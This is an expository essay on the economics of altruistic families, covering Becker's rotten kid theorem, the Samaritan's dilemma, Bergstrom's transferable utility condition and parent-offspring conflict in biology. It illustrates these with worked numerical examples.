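A parent who can rewrite her will can move last for as long as she lives. After her death, Tom can harm Jane without affecting what he inherits. She can get around this by leaving the money to her husband, who can then adjust his own gifts and will. In the Cleveland study, people often left most of their property to their spouses, partly so that the surviving spouses would have something to bargain with when they needed help from the children.

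The law can take the final decision away from the parent. Bernheim and colleagues mention that Sweden required parents to divide most of their estates equally among their children. If the parent must leave Tom 30 whatever he does to Jane, she is in the same position as the parent who gave it to him at the start of the year.

Holding money back also has disadvantages. McGarry (2001), in *The cost of equality*, describes gifts during a parent's lifetime as the most straightforward way to reduce estate taxes. Young adults may need money long before they inherit it, especially if they cannot borrow. The parent also risks outliving her money if she avoids annuities, which would pay her an income for life but leave nothing to bequeath. Bernheim and colleagues observed that many wealthy Americans passed up the tax advantages of giving early and that few retirees bought annuities privately. They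 explained both as attempts to keep influence over the children, though people might also keep their money in case they need it themselves.

In Tom and Jane's family, waiting is worthwhile only if it costs the family less than the 6 it loses when Tom harms Jane. If waiting meant losing 10 to estate taxes, everyone would end up with about 46.70. If the giver instead gave first, anticipating that Tom would harm Jane, everyone would end up with 48.

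But the parent doesn't have to hold back everything. Suppose she gives Jane 30 and Tom 23 right away and keeps the last 7 of Tom's gift until the end of the year. If Tom harms Jane, he has 49, which is more than an equal share, so his mother gives him nothing more and uses her own money to help Jane. If he leaves Jane alone, he gets the 7 and ends up with 50. The parent therefore needs to keep back only slightly more than Tom could gain by misbehaving, as long as he doesn't spend the early gift and come back for more.

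## Effort: how a kid gains by working less

A mother who gives last can stop Tom from harming Jane, but she also lets him choose how little to earn before she decides on his gift. If he wants only money, he gains nothing by earning less. If he also likes free time, he can work less and let her make up part of the lost pay.

### A son who could earn 60

Suppose that Tom is an only child. His mother has 60, and he would earn 60 if he worked all the time. His utility is

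ln(his consumption) + ln(share of his time that is free)

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises ever more slowly, so each extra unit of money or time is worth less to him than the one before. His mother's aim is ln(her own consumption) plus Tom's utility.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying, so Tom ranks outcomes by his consumption times his share of free time. This product can serve as a score for his wellbeing, since it is the amount of money that would make him equally well off if he did no work. Without his mother's help, Tom does best by working half the time and earning 30, which gives him a score of 15.

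To find the mother's first best, suppose that Tom works a share x of the time. The family then has 60 + 60x. She divides it equally, because another unit of money is worth the same to both of them only when they have the same amount, and each consumes 30 + 30x. Her aim becomes 2 ln(30 + 30x) + ln(1 − x), which is largest when

2/(1 + x) = 1/(1 − x)

The solution is x = 1/3. Tom earns 20, she gives him 20, and each of them consumes 40.

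If Tom chooses first, he knows that his mother will divide the money equally whatever he does, so he maximizes ln(30 + 30x) + ln(1 − x). Working more raises his utility at the rate 1/(1 + x) through consumption and lowers it at the rate 1/(1 − x) through lost free time. The loss is greater whenever x is above zero, so he does not work at all. She gives him 30, and each of them consumes 30. Tom has 10 less to spend than in the first best, but his score rises from 26.7 to 30. His mother also has 10 less to spend, and she is worse off even though her utility includes Tom's gain.

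The outcome is also inefficient. If Tom worked 29% of the time and his mother gave him 24.9, his score would still be 30, and she would have 35.1 instead of 30.

| | Share of time Tom works | Tom earns | Mother gives | Mother consumes | Tom consumes | Tom's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First best | 0.33 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 26.7 |
| Tom moves first | 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Efficient, and as good for Tom | 0.29 | 17.6 | 24.9 | 35.1 | 42.4 | 30 |

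Tom will not choose on his own to spend 29% of his time working. If he did, his mother would divide the money equally once he had earned the 17.6, leaving him with 38.8 to spend instead of 42.4 and a score of only 27.4.

She can solve the problem by giving him 20 at the start of the year, if she cannot add to it later. Tom then chooses x to maximize ln(20 + 60x) + ln(1 − x), which again gives x = 1/3 and restores the first best. But if she could add to the gift, Tom would stay idle. At the end of the year he would have 20 and she would have 40, so she would want to give him another 10.

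Giving first works here because once the gift is fixed, Tom's work affects only him, unlike the harm he could do to Jane. So a mother whose son can both slack off and harm his sister cannot reach her first best just by choosing when to give.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan named this problem in 1975 in *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, an essay that the *Independent Review* reprinted in 2025. He looked beyond the family and traced a range of social problems to a single source, modern people's compassion. In a column for ProMarket, Alain Marciano explains that people usually worry about the recipients of help, who may lose their self-reliance and demand ever more of it. Buchanan pointed out that the giver can suffer lasting harm too, and in Tom's family only the giver suffers.

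Buchanan distinguished active and passive versions of the Samaritan's dilemma. According to Dijkstra, a passive Samaritan's preferences can be represented by a payoff that depends only on how much he donates, while an active Samaritan's payoff must also depend on what the recipient does. Once he has donated, the active Samaritan wants the recipient to go to work, but the recipient would rather stay in bed.

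Tom's mother faces the passive dilemma. Once she has given him 20, she is happy for him to work as much or as little as he likes, because she wants for him what he wants for himself. An active Samaritan would still mind if Tom didn't work, so giving first would not solve the Samaritan's problem.

This difference affects whether altruism alone can explain the dilemma. Buchanan made no assumption about why the Samaritan helps. *Altruism and Strategic Courage* adds altruism to his original model and concludes that the dilemma arises there only if the Samaritan also dislikes helping someone who gives nothing in return. In Dijkstra's version, where the recipient can work a little more or less and the Samaritan can vary the gift, altruism is enough. Tom's mother, for example, loses even though she does not dislike helping an idler.

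Bergstrom arrived at much the same game starting from Becker's theorem. His 1989 article includes a parent who distributes money after her "lazy rotten kids" have decided how hard to work. Dijkstra notes that Bergstrom did not identify this as the Samaritan's dilemma, and neither did Hendrik Jürges, who analyzed the game for particular kinds of parents in 2000. Bergstrom's phrase was still in use in 2013, when Cremer and Roeder published *Long-term care and lazy rotten kids*.

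Marciano writes that Samaritans need "strategic courage", the resolve to withhold help now to improve how people behave later. Tom's mother would find this very hard. If she threatened to give an idle Tom nothing, carrying out the threat would leave her with 60 at the end of the year and him with nothing to live on, so she would want to relent.

Schmidtchen (1999) classifies the dilemma as a problem of time inconsistency, in which the plan a person thinks best beforehand is one she will not want to carry out when the time comes. He considered punishing the recipient when the game is repeated, changing the order of play within a single game, and handing the decision to an agent, and concluded that only the last of these works. According to *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma* (Dughera and Marciano, 2025), Buchanan himself recommended an ethic of individual responsibility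 and institutions that keep personal involvement out of welfare programs.

Handing the money to a less generous agent may not be enough to make Tom work. Suppose his mother gives her 60 to an uncle who puts half as much weight on Tom's utility as she does, and who decides what to give after seeing what Tom earns. The uncle would give an idle Tom 20. Tom's score would fall from 30 to 20, but that is still better than the 15 he could manage alone, and working would only reduce the gift, so he would still not work. Tom would start to work only if the uncle cared less than a third as much as his mother does, and then he would get no help. A trustee instructed to pay out 20 and no more would do better, as long as the mother could not give Tom extra money herself.

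### Why idleness pays

For every unit Tom earns, his mother gives him half a unit less. The theorem still held in the family that cared only about money, where the parent also shared out Tom's gains. Here, though, Tom gives up free time to work, and his mother does not share that loss. If he stays idle instead of working a third of the time, the family loses 20 units. His mother bears half of that loss, while he keeps all the extra free time.

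If Tom's dislike of work were equivalent to a sum of money, so that his utility was his consumption minus that sum, his parent would treat it as a loss of income and give him more to make up for part of it. He would then work as much as she wanted. This is a case of Bergstrom's more general condition for the theorem.

Dijkstra explains what goes wrong in the passive dilemma by looking at how effort changes the value of money. Let U be the recipient's payoff, x his effort and y the gift. The more he works, the more money he has, and the less another unit of it is worth to him:

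∂²U/∂y∂x < 0

The giver's first best requires that, with the gift held fixed, a little more work would neither help nor hurt the recipient:

∂U/∂x = 0

When the recipient moves first, he also takes into account that the gift will change:

∂U/∂x + (∂U/∂y)(dy/dx) = 0

The second term is negative, because the gift shrinks as he works more. The first term must therefore be positive, so he stops while more work would still benefit him if the gift stayed the same. When Tom is idle and receives a gift of 30, the first term is 1 and the second is −1.

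In Dijkstra's terms, the recipient has lowered the price of his own payoff. Raising Tom's consumption by 1% costs his mother about 0.40 when he has 40 to spend, but only 0.30 when he has 30. By working less, Tom makes it cheaper for her to help him, so she gives more.

Bergstrom describes a kid who has a further advantage because leisure and consumption are complements for him, meaning that each is worth more when he has more of the other. A son who likes to travel gets little from extra money if he works every day. If he stops working, extra money becomes more valuable to him because he is poorer and because he has time to spend it. Only the first reason applies to Tom, but it is enough to make him stay in bed instead of working.

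### When the head cannot see effort or need

Tom's mother loses even though she knows everything about him. Gordon Tullock, who commented on Becker's argument in 1977, thought that real altruists would do even worse because they know so little. In Collins's summary of the comment, someone who stops working loses a lot of income but only a little utility, since he no longer has to work. An altruist who looks only at the lost income may therefore give him too much. If Tom's mother saw only his bank balance, she would think he was worse off with 30 instead of 40, although he is better off than before.

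Becker replied that relatives and close neighbours know each other well. Collins points out that parents don't know their children perfectly, but even perfect knowledge would not get Tom to work if his mother gave last. With his preferences, her gift is 30 minus half his earnings, and she would give that amount whether he earned little because he was lazy or because nobody would hire him.

Her ignorance matters more if she tries to solve the problem by giving first, because the right gift depends on how much Tom could earn. If he could earn at most 45 instead of 60, her first best would be to give him 25. He would then work two-ninths of the time and earn 10, and each would consume 35. If Tom can earn 60, he therefore has a reason to say he can earn only 45, because a gift of 25 would give him a score of 30.1 instead of 26.7.

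If she can see his earnings, she can make the gift depend on them. Suppose she offers him 20 if he earns 20 and 26 if he earns nothing. The abler Tom takes the first offer, because it gives him a score of 26.7 instead of 26, and he works as much as she wants. The less able Tom would have to work 44% of the time to earn 20, for a score of only 22.2, so he takes the 26 and doesn't work. He ends up with slightly less than the 27.2 he would have had if his mother had known his ability, and she has 34 instead of 35.

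These offers have to be binding. Once Tom had earned nothing and taken the 26, his mother would have 34 and would want to give him another 4. An able Tom who expected this would stay idle too.

Economists have studied such arrangements in more general settings. Dijkstra says that an altruist can use incentive payments when others know things that she does not, and cites a 1996 article by Helmuth Cremer and Pierre Pestieau on bequests as a "discipline device" for heirs. He adds that these payments need not be plain sums of money, since a parent can subsidize behaviour that benefits the rest of the family, such as chores. He lists Franz Wirl's "Paternalistic Principals" (1999) and a 2004 article by Johan Lagerlöf among the models in which people have different information.

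Hidden need can also make the recipient behave better. The 2002 version of Lagerlöf's *Efficiency-Enhancing Signalling in the Samaritan's Dilemma* studies saving instead of work. The recipient is tempted to save too little because he expects help later. Lagerlöf begins with a recipient who is either rich or poor and either saves or squanders his money. The altruist gives him nothing if he saves. If he squanders his money, she wants to give him a lot when he is poor and a little when he is rich.

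If the altruist knows whether the recipient is rich or poor, he squanders his money in either case. If she doesn't know, there is an equilibrium in which the rich man squanders and the poor man saves. She assumes that anyone who squanders is rich and gives him only a little, so the poor man does better by saving. His payoff is 2 instead of the 3 he would get if she knew he was poor, while hers rises from 2 to 4. But if the recipient is at least as likely to be poor as rich, there is another equilibrium in which both kinds squander and receive a lot.

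In Lagerlöf's main model, the recipient can save any part of his money, and his need depends on how much he cares about later consumption. We can apply Lagerlöf's formulas to a mother and son who have 60 each. The son decides how much of his money to spend this year and how much to save for next year, when the mother decides how much to give him. A needy son values next year's consumption 0.9 times as much as this year's, and a less needy son values it 0.5 times as much. The mother values her son's utility as much as her own.

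If the mother knew how needy her son was, he would save nothing either way, and she would give him 28.4 if he was needy and 20 if he was less needy. When only he knows, the less needy son still saves nothing and gets 20. The needy son gets 20.5 and saves about 15, just enough that the less needy son would not want to imitate him. Having to prove that he is needy raises his saving most of the way to the efficient amount, 18.6.

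If the mother gave the needy son's utility 1.9 times as much weight, he would save 11.8 when 10.5 would be efficient. Lagerlöf found more generally that a needy recipient may save too much if the giver is altruistic enough. The less needy recipient's saving is as inefficient as before.

Lagerlöf expected the objection that family members already know each other's preferences. He answered that they know them because they have so many chances to communicate and watch each other. In his model, too, the giver ends up knowing exactly how needy the recipient is, but only because the needy recipient has given something up to show her.

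Whether hidden need would also make Tom work harder depends on why he is needy. If he has to pay for expensive medicine, an hour's wages are worth more to him than to a healthy son, so he could prove his need by working long hours. If he is needy because his wages are low, working long hours wouldn't prove his need, since a more able son could earn the same amount with less effort. The less able Tom in the earlier example showed his need by staying at home.

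### Lambs that call wolves

Biologists had a similar argument about whether offspring serve their parents' interests. In their version, payoffs are measured in surviving descendants, and genes determine how each animal behaves. Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2000), in *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?*, trace the dispute to 1974, the year of Becker's theorem. Robert Trivers argued that year that the genetic interests of parents and offspring differ, so offspring will often act against their parents' interests, while Richard Alexander argued that parents should prevail.

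One of Alexander's two reasons was that a gene making a youngster exploit its mother would also be present in some of that youngster's own young, who would exploit it in turn. He concluded that the gene could not spread. Richard Dawkins agreed that this was a disadvantage but denied that it was decisive. Because full siblings share a rare gene only half the time, a selfish youngster still does well if it gains at least half of what its close relatives lose. Alexander accepted this and withdrew the argument.

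His second reason was that a parent is bigger and stronger and can impose its will. This is close to Becker's argument that the head controls the money. But being stronger doesn't help a parent know how hungry its young are, and Dawkins suggested that they could lie about it. Amotz Zahavi suggested that they could also blackmail it. A chick that screams until it is fed may attract predators, so its parent has to feed it or risk losing it.

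In 1982, Marcus Feldman and Ilan Eshel built a model in which parents can take resources away from greedy offspring. Bergstrom and Bergstrom call it "strikingly similar" to Becker's. Feldman and Eshel found that this power does not always make the offspring behave as the parents want. In a 1991 model, they let offspring handicap themselves so that they needed more food to have the same chance of survival, and found that this can spread under some conditions. Those offspring resemble Tom, who makes himself poorer to get a larger gift. But Tom also enjoys his idleness, whereas a handicap helps the offspring only by bringing extra food.

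Bergstrom and Bergstrom consider a ewe that has one lamb in each of two years. Nursing the first lamb longer makes it more likely to survive the winter but makes the second less likely to survive. Natural selection would lead a ewe with full control to wean the first lamb at the age that maximizes the number of survivors. A first lamb with full control would give its sibling's chance of survival only a fraction of the weight it gives its own. That fraction is the probability that the sibling shares a rare gene with it, which is one half if they have the same father and one quarter if they don't.

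Suppose the lambs have the same father and survive at the following rates, which are invented but fit the model's assumptions.

| First lamb weaned at | First lamb survives | Second lamb survives | Expected survivors | First lamb's chance plus half of its sibling's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 67% | 71% | 1.38 | 1.025 |
| 8 weeks | 72% | 64% | 1.36 | 1.040 |

The ewe does best if she weans her first lamb at 6 weeks, but the lamb does best if she waits until 8. She is strong enough to stop nursing whenever she likes, but suppose the lamb's genes make it respond to weaning before 8 weeks by bleating until a wolf eats it. If she weans it at 6 weeks, she loses it and can expect only 0.71 survivors, compared with 1.36 if she nurses it for 8 weeks.

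A rational lamb would not carry out this threat, and a rational ewe would ignore it. Bergstrom and Bergstrom mention that Arthur Robson, as a child, threatened to hold his breath until his mother bought him an ice cream. She refused, and he did not carry out the threat. But a lamb whose genes fix its behaviour will bleat even when bleating is fatal, so it has the commitment that a rational kid lacks.

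Whether such blackmail lasts depends on how the genes are inherited. In the model, one gene controls how a sheep behaves as a lamb and another controls how it behaves as a mother. If mutations affect only one of these genes at a time, any weaning age from 6 to 8 weeks can persist. When all ewes nurse for 7 weeks and all lambs insist on 7, a lamb that insists on 8 weeks is eaten, and a ewe that stops nursing at 6 weeks loses her first lamb.

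The result changes if sheep always inherit the two genes together. For this case, Bergstrom and Bergstrom consider a mutation, which they call Alexandrian, that makes lambs accept whatever their mothers offer and makes mothers wean at the age that is best for themselves. They prove that this mutation can invade any population that weans at a different age, and that once it is established, no other combination of demands and offers can displace it.

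This is surprising, because the first ewes to carry the mutation raise fewer lambs. Suppose a ewe with one copy of the mutation weans at 6 weeks, while all other sheep wean at 8. Her first lamb has an even chance of inheriting the mutation. If it does, it accepts being weaned and survives 67% of the time. If it doesn't, it bleats and dies. She raises about 1.05 lambs on average, compared with 1.36 for a normal ewe. But none of the lambs she loses by refusing to nurse carry the mutation. On average, she raises 0.69 lambs that carry it, while a normal ewe raises only 0.68 that carry a given copy of the normal gene. The mutation spreads until no lambs bleat.

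Sheep do not always inherit two genes together, because recombination can separate them when an animal passes its genes on. If r is the probability that this happens in one generation, a ewe with both halves of the mutation passes them on together to a share (1 − r)/2 of her lambs. Bergstrom and Bergstrom show that the mutation can still invade if

(1 − r) × (survivors at the mother's preferred age) > survivors at the current age

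With the figures above, 1.38(1 − r) must be greater than 1.36, so r must be below about 1.5%. Mothers can therefore resist this modest demand only if the genes are very tightly linked. Linkage could be looser if the demand were more damaging. For example, r could be as high as 13% if the demand reduced the expected number of survivors to 1.2. When the genes are inherited independently, r is one half, and the double mutants would have to survive more than twice as well as normal lambs to spread.

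## Transferable utility: the exact condition for the theorem

A kid can profit at the family's expense without being lazy. Bergstrom (1995), in *A Survey of Theories of the Family*, retells one of Becker's examples, in which a husband likes to read in bed but the light keeps his wife awake. The husband controls the family budget, so he is the head, and he gives his wife a generous share because he loves her. He turns the light out earlier than he otherwise would, though not as early as she would like. While he is away, an electrician offers to disconnect the light for good. The wife is sure her husband would never find out why it stopped working.

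She is selfish and dislikes the light, but Becker argued that she would turn the offer down. Her husband wouldn't blame her, but he would be worse off without his reading, and Becker treated this like a loss of family income. If her wellbeing is a normal good for him, he will buy less of it by changing his gift so that she is worse off than before, even though she sleeps better.

In his 1989 article, Bergstrom showed that with reasonable utility functions the wife would be better off accepting. In an invented example, the couple has 100 to spend, and each person's wellbeing is the money he or she spends multiplied by a number that depends on the light. The number is 1.5 for the husband and 0.8 for the wife when the light works, and 1 for both when it doesn't. The husband wants to maximize the product of their wellbeings, so he divides the money equally in either case.

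| | Husband and wife spend | Husband's wellbeing | Wife's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light works | 50, 50 | 75 | 40 |
| Light disconnected | 50, 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Light works and wife gets more | 37.5, 62.5 | 56.25 | 50 |

The husband would rather keep the light, because 75 × 40 is more than 50 × 50. The wife is 10 better off without it, so she accepts the electrician's offer. The last row shows that this is inefficient, since the couple could keep the light and make him better off without making her worse off. But as long as the light works, he prefers to divide the money equally, so she can't rely on him to give her 62.5.

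Becker was right that the husband loses, but he overlooked that disconnecting the light also changes how much wellbeing the husband gives up to make his wife happier. While the light works, a dollar adds 0.8 to her wellbeing and would have added 1.5 to his, so he gives up almost 1.9 units of his own for each unit she gains. Without the light, he gives up 1. Less wellbeing is available to him overall, but he now gives up less for each unit of hers, so he chooses to give her more. Economists call this response to the changed trade-off a substitution effect.

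### How spoiling a sister's pleasures can pay

The wife at least gets a dark bedroom. A kid can also gain from damage that does him no direct good. Suppose a mother has 100 to divide between Tom and Jane, who have no money of their own. She keeps nothing for herself and maximizes

√u₁ + √u₂

where u₁ is Tom's wellbeing and u₂ is Jane's. At first, each child's wellbeing equals the money he or she receives, x₁ or x₂, so she gives them 50 each.

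Tom can pick so many quarrels at home that Jane enjoys everything she buys half as much, which makes her wellbeing x₂/2. The quarrels also cost the family 10, leaving his mother with 90. Another unit of money now adds 1/(2√x₁) to her total if she gives it to Tom and 1/(2√(2x₂)) if she gives it to Jane. These are equal when x₁ = 2x₂, so she gives Tom 60 and Jane 30. Tom gains 10, while Jane's wellbeing falls from 50 to 15.

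If Tom had only wasted the 10, each child would have received 45. By spoiling Jane's pleasures as well, he moves another 15 from her to himself. He gains as long as the quarrels cost the family less than 25. More generally, Bergstrom says that a selfish kid may reduce family income if doing so makes it cheaper for the parent to invest in his wellbeing instead of his sibling's. Before the quarrels, Tom's mother had to give up a unit of Jane's wellbeing to give Tom one more, but now she gives up only half a unit.

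Other mothers would respond differently to the same quarrels.

| What the mother wants | Money for Tom and Jane before | Money for Tom and Jane after | Wellbeing of Tom and Jane after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of square roots | 50, 50 | 60, 30 | 60, 15 |
| Largest product | 50, 50 | 45, 45 | 45, 22.5 |
| Equal wellbeing | 50, 50 | 30, 60 | 30, 30 |

A mother who insists on equal wellbeing takes so much from Tom to compensate Jane that he loses 20. With such a mother, Tom can make himself happier only by making Jane happier too, however much each of them benefits from money. If the mother also kept Tom's wellbeing equal to her own, even a lazy Tom would do some work.

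The mother who maximizes the sum of square roots could protect Jane by giving each child 50 in advance. Tom gets nothing from the quarrels themselves, so he would then have no reason to start them. The same policy failed when he could make 6 for himself at Jane's expense.

### The condition

Bergstrom looked for a condition on the kids that would make the theorem hold for every head who treats their wellbeing as a normal good. According to his survey, David Johnson obtained similar results independently in 1990. Bergstrom's condition is that each kid's utility has the form

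uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

Here xᵢ is the money kid i spends and a is the list of everyone's actions. A(a) is the wellbeing that another unit of money brings, which can depend on the actions but must be the same for every kid. Bᵢ(a) is the direct effect of the actions on kid i's wellbeing, for example by tiring him out or keeping him awake, and it can differ between kids.

The head divides the whole family income, m(a), so the amounts the kids spend add up to m(a). The sum of their utilities is therefore

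A(a)m(a) + ΣBᵢ(a)

which we can call F(a). Once the kids have acted, F(a) is fixed. If the head moves a unit of money from Tom to Jane, Tom loses A(a) and Jane gains A(a), so she can share out wellbeing just as she would share out income. The proof for the family that cares only about money then applies with F(a) in place of family income, so if the head is rich enough, each kid does best by making F(a) as large as possible.

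This is transferable utility, which Bergstrom calls conditional because it has to hold for any given actions. In the family that cares only about money, A(a) is 1 and every Bᵢ(a) is zero, so F(a) is family income. In other families, the kids maximize F(a) instead of income, as the first-best reading of the theorem requires. For example, a son whose mother cares about his happiness will refuse a night shift if he minds the lost sleep more than the family gains from his pay.

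Becker's reasoning about the night light is also correct for a couple that meets this condition. Suppose reading is worth 20 to the husband and the lost sleep is worth 10 to the wife, however much money each of them has. If they have 100 to spend, their wellbeings add up to 110 with the light and 100 if the electrician disconnects it. A husband who maximizes the product of their wellbeings divides the total equally, so the wife keeps the light because she ends up with 55 with it and 50 without it.

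To see why A(a) must be the same for everyone, suppose a unit of money brings Tom A₁ units of wellbeing and Jane A₂. Moving money from Jane to Tom then lowers her wellbeing by A₂/A₁ units for each unit it adds to his. If Tom's quarrelling cuts A₂ from 1 to ½ and leaves A₁ unchanged, it halves the wellbeing Jane loses for each unit he gains. The condition can still hold if Jane always gets twice as much wellbeing from money as Tom does, because we can measure hers in units twice as large. It fails when somebody's actions can change the ratio.

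### Nested and parallel frontiers

Bergstrom also states the condition geometrically. Plot Tom's wellbeing along one axis and Jane's along the other, and mark the best combinations that their mother could reach by dividing the money after they have acted in a certain way. These combinations form the utility possibility frontier for those actions. Under Bergstrom's condition, it is the straight line

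u₁ + u₂ = F(a)

for all divisions in which both children receive some money. Other actions move the line in or out but cannot tilt it, so the frontiers are nested, meaning that one lies inside the next, and parallel.

The quarrels change the frontier from u₁ + u₂ = 100 to u₁ + 2u₂ = 90. The second line lies entirely inside the first, so whatever the mother does after the quarrels, she could have made both children better off without the quarrels. But the lines aren't parallel, and Tom gains from the change in slope.

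Frontiers can also cross. In an example from Bergstrom's survey, two people have $3 between them and can buy something they would share for $2. Without it, each person's wellbeing equals the money he spends. With it, a dollar is worth 2 to the first person and 4 to the second, but they have only $1 left. The frontiers are

u₁ + u₂ = 3 without the shared good

u₁/2 + u₂/4 = 1 with it

They cross where the first person has 1 and the second has 2. The family should buy the shared good if the second person is to have more than 2, but not if he is to have less.

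Suppose the head of this family maximizes u₁ × u₂². Without the shared good, she gives $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, so their wellbeings are 1 and 2. With the shared good, she divides the remaining dollar so that their wellbeings are 2/3 and 8/3, and she prefers this outcome. But if the first person decides whether to buy the good, he refuses, because his wellbeing would fall from 1 to 2/3.

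If two frontiers cross in this way, the theorem can fail for some head. Suppose a head limited to one of the frontiers would choose the point where they cross. She can do better on the other frontier, but only by making one of the kids worse off, and that kid may be the one whose action determines which frontier she faces.

The first person's refusal also qualifies Dijkstra's claim that an outcome is efficient only if it is the head's first best. Wellbeings of 1 and 2 are efficient because the family cannot raise one without lowering the other. Dijkstra's claim concerns families whose members can adjust their actions a little at a time, whereas this family must either buy the shared good or do without.

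Bergstrom shows that we can turn any downward-sloping frontier into a straight line by choosing suitable units for each person's utility, so we can learn little from a single frontier about whether utility is transferable. Transferable utility is a demanding condition because the same units must straighten the frontiers for all the family's possible actions and budgets.

### Which families satisfy it

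Bergstrom complains that some economists think utility is transferable whenever everyone wants some good that people can divide and exchange. This isn't enough, because the couple with the night light both want money, but the wife can still change how much utility each of them gets from it. He says others think utility is transferable only when it rises linearly with the quantity of some good, which is too strict.

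A family satisfies the condition if its members buy ordinary goods at fixed prices, share nothing, and affect one another only through their incomes. Tom may buy bicycles and Jane may buy books, but their tastes don't matter, because moving a dollar from one to the other always changes what each can spend by a dollar. Bergstrom includes free time among the goods people buy, at the price of the wages they give up. This works if each member receives a share of what the family could earn and pays for free time out of that share, but not for a lazy kid who takes his free time before the head decides on his gift.

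If someone's actions can change prices, the theorem also requires everyone in the family to spend an extra dollar in the same way. Suppose instead that Tom would spend it on bicycles and Jane on books. If Tom persuades the family to move to a town where bicycles are cheap and books are expensive, a dollar buys more of what he wants and less of what she wants, which tilts the frontier in his favour. Family members can still have different basic needs, so Jane might have to buy medicine before anything else.

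Cooking and other work at home need not prevent utility from being transferable either. If doubling the ingredients and time always doubles the number of meals, each meal costs the same, as if the family bought it in a shop. If large batches are cheaper per meal, the cost per meal depends on how much the family eats, and utility is typically no longer transferable.

Annoyances and favours satisfy the condition if each is worth a fixed sum to the person who experiences it. This covers Becker's case of the relative who eats with his fingers, as long as the others' disgust doesn't depend on how rich they are.

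Families also share heating, a garden and the place where they live. Suppose Tom and Jane's family has 10, and Tom decides how much of it, Y, to spend on heating. In another of Bergstrom's examples, the utilities are

u₁ = x₁ + √Y and u₂ = x₂ + 3√Y

so Jane cares three times as much about heating as Tom does. They add up to 10 − Y + 4√Y, which is largest when Y = 4. If Tom had to pay for the heating himself and cared only about his own warmth, he would spend just ¼. But if his mother divides the remaining money so that the children are equally well off, he ends up with 7 when he spends 4 and less than 6 when he spends ¼. He heats the house as much as she would like.

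In this example, neither child would pay more for heating if they had more money. Bergstrom's condition also allows willingness to pay to rise with income, as long as an extra dollar raises it by the same amount for everyone. The two people with $3 violate this condition because the first would give up half of whatever money he had for the shared good, while the second would give up three quarters.

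When a family meets the condition, the best amount to spend on shared goods doesn't depend on who gets the rest of the money. An economist who saw only the family's total purchases could treat it as a single consumer, which is what Becker wanted to show. Bergstrom acknowledges in the abstract of his 1989 article that the condition is restrictive, but argues that it still covers an interesting class of cases. The condition is least plausible for large decisions. He cites work by Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak in which the theorem fails dramatically when families decide whether to move or have a child.

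### Giving first and giving last

In Bergstrom's model, the head divides a sum of money after the kids have acted. Dijkstra lets her give anything that benefits a kid, such as her time, and asks when she can be sure of reaching her first-best outcome, whatever her altruistic aims.

Suppose she gives first. Each kid then does what is best for himself and ignores everyone else. Let xᵢ be how much kid i does of something, U₀ the head's own payoff, and Uⱼ the payoff of another kid, j. Let pⱼ be the price of kid j's payoff, or how much of her own payoff the head must give up to raise his by one unit. Dijkstra proves that she reaches her first best for any altruistic aims if and only if

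∂U₀/∂xᵢ + Σpⱼ ∂Uⱼ/∂xᵢ = 0

where the sum covers all the kids except i. In words, a little more of what kid i does must have no net effect on the others, when we count each effect at the price the head would pay to produce it. This has to hold only at the actions that are best for the family.

For example, Tom might practise the trumpet, which his mother enjoys and Jane hates. Suppose that at the best amount of practice, another minute would be worth 1 to his mother and would lower Jane's payoff by 1, and that the price of Jane's payoff is 1. The effects cancel, so his mother can give him a fixed sum in advance and let him practise for as long as he likes. In the 2002 version of his article, Dijkstra required each of these effects to be zero, which would have ruled this family out.

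If the head gives last, she reaches her first best for any altruistic aims if and only if the kids cannot manipulate the prices of their payoffs. Dijkstra shows that we must then be able to write the payoffs as

Uᵢ = Gᵢ(x) + zᵢ for each kid

U₀ = G₀(x) − F(z₁, …, zₙ) for the head

where x lists the kids' actions. The functions Gᵢ and G₀ contain the direct effects of those actions, zᵢ is what the head's help adds to kid i's payoff, and F is what all the help costs her. The kids' actions can change how much money it takes to provide zᵢ. But they must not change any price through the amounts of help she chooses:

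Σₗ (∂²F/∂zⱼ∂zₗ)(∂Gₗ/∂xᵢ) = 0 for all kids i and j

where the sum runs over all the kids.

This always holds when each unit of help costs the head the same, but it can also hold when the price rises. Suppose the mother gives Jane money and helps Tom with his homework, and each hour of help is harder to spare than the last. The price of Tom's payoff then rises as she helps him more. If the kids' actions affect Tom only through the help he gets, she can still reach her first best by moving last.

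When the condition holds, the same set of actions is best no matter how the head wants to divide the benefits. The kids act as if they were all maximizing the sum of the Gs. In Bergstrom's setting, where the head divides a sum of money among the kids and doesn't care about her own payoff, the condition reduces to his formula.

Dijkstra also corrects a detail of Bergstrom's theorem. Bergstrom claimed that his formula was necessary only if money was "important enough", meaning that under some list of actions, enough money could bring any kid the wellbeing he could reach under any other list. Dijkstra argues that we don't need to assume this separately.

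Suppose a family would usually do better in the city, but no amount it could afford to pay Jane would make her as happy there as she could be in the country. The country frontier then extends further in Jane's favour than the city frontier. Since the city is better for other divisions, the frontiers must cross, and the theorem fails for some head. So the theorem can hold for every head and every way in which actions can affect the family's budget only if money is important enough.

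### Kids who pay for something they share

In *Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection*, Cornes and Silva (1999) seemed to have found a large class of well-behaved families without transferable utility. In their model, each kid can contribute part of his income to something the whole family shares, such as repairs to the house. The parent then redistributes the remaining money. Unlike Becker's head, she has no money of her own, so she must take from one kid to give to another.

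The parent's division depends on the total contribution, Q, not on who contributed what, so each kid's final wellbeing depends only on Q. If every kid contributes something, each must be at a point where a small change in Q would not affect his wellbeing. The change would then not affect how well the parent's aims are met either, so Q satisfies the condition for her first best. This argument holds for any form of the kids' utilities.

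The result in *Rotten Kids, Purity, and Perfection* depends on every kid contributing, and Chiappori and Werning's (2002) comment on the paper showed that this almost never happens. Each kid has a preferred total contribution, and two kids with different tastes generally prefer different totals. The kid who prefers the smaller total stops contributing once it is reached, and the other pays for the rest.

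We can put figures into one of Chiappori and Werning's examples. Suppose Jane earns 100 and Tom 20, and their utilities are

ln(money left to spend) + b × ln(Q)

with b = 3 for Jane and b = 1 for Tom. The parent maximizes the sum of their utilities, so she divides the remaining money equally. Tom's favourite total is 60 and Jane's is 90, while the parent would choose 80. Jane contributes 90 and Tom nothing, and each has 15 left to spend.

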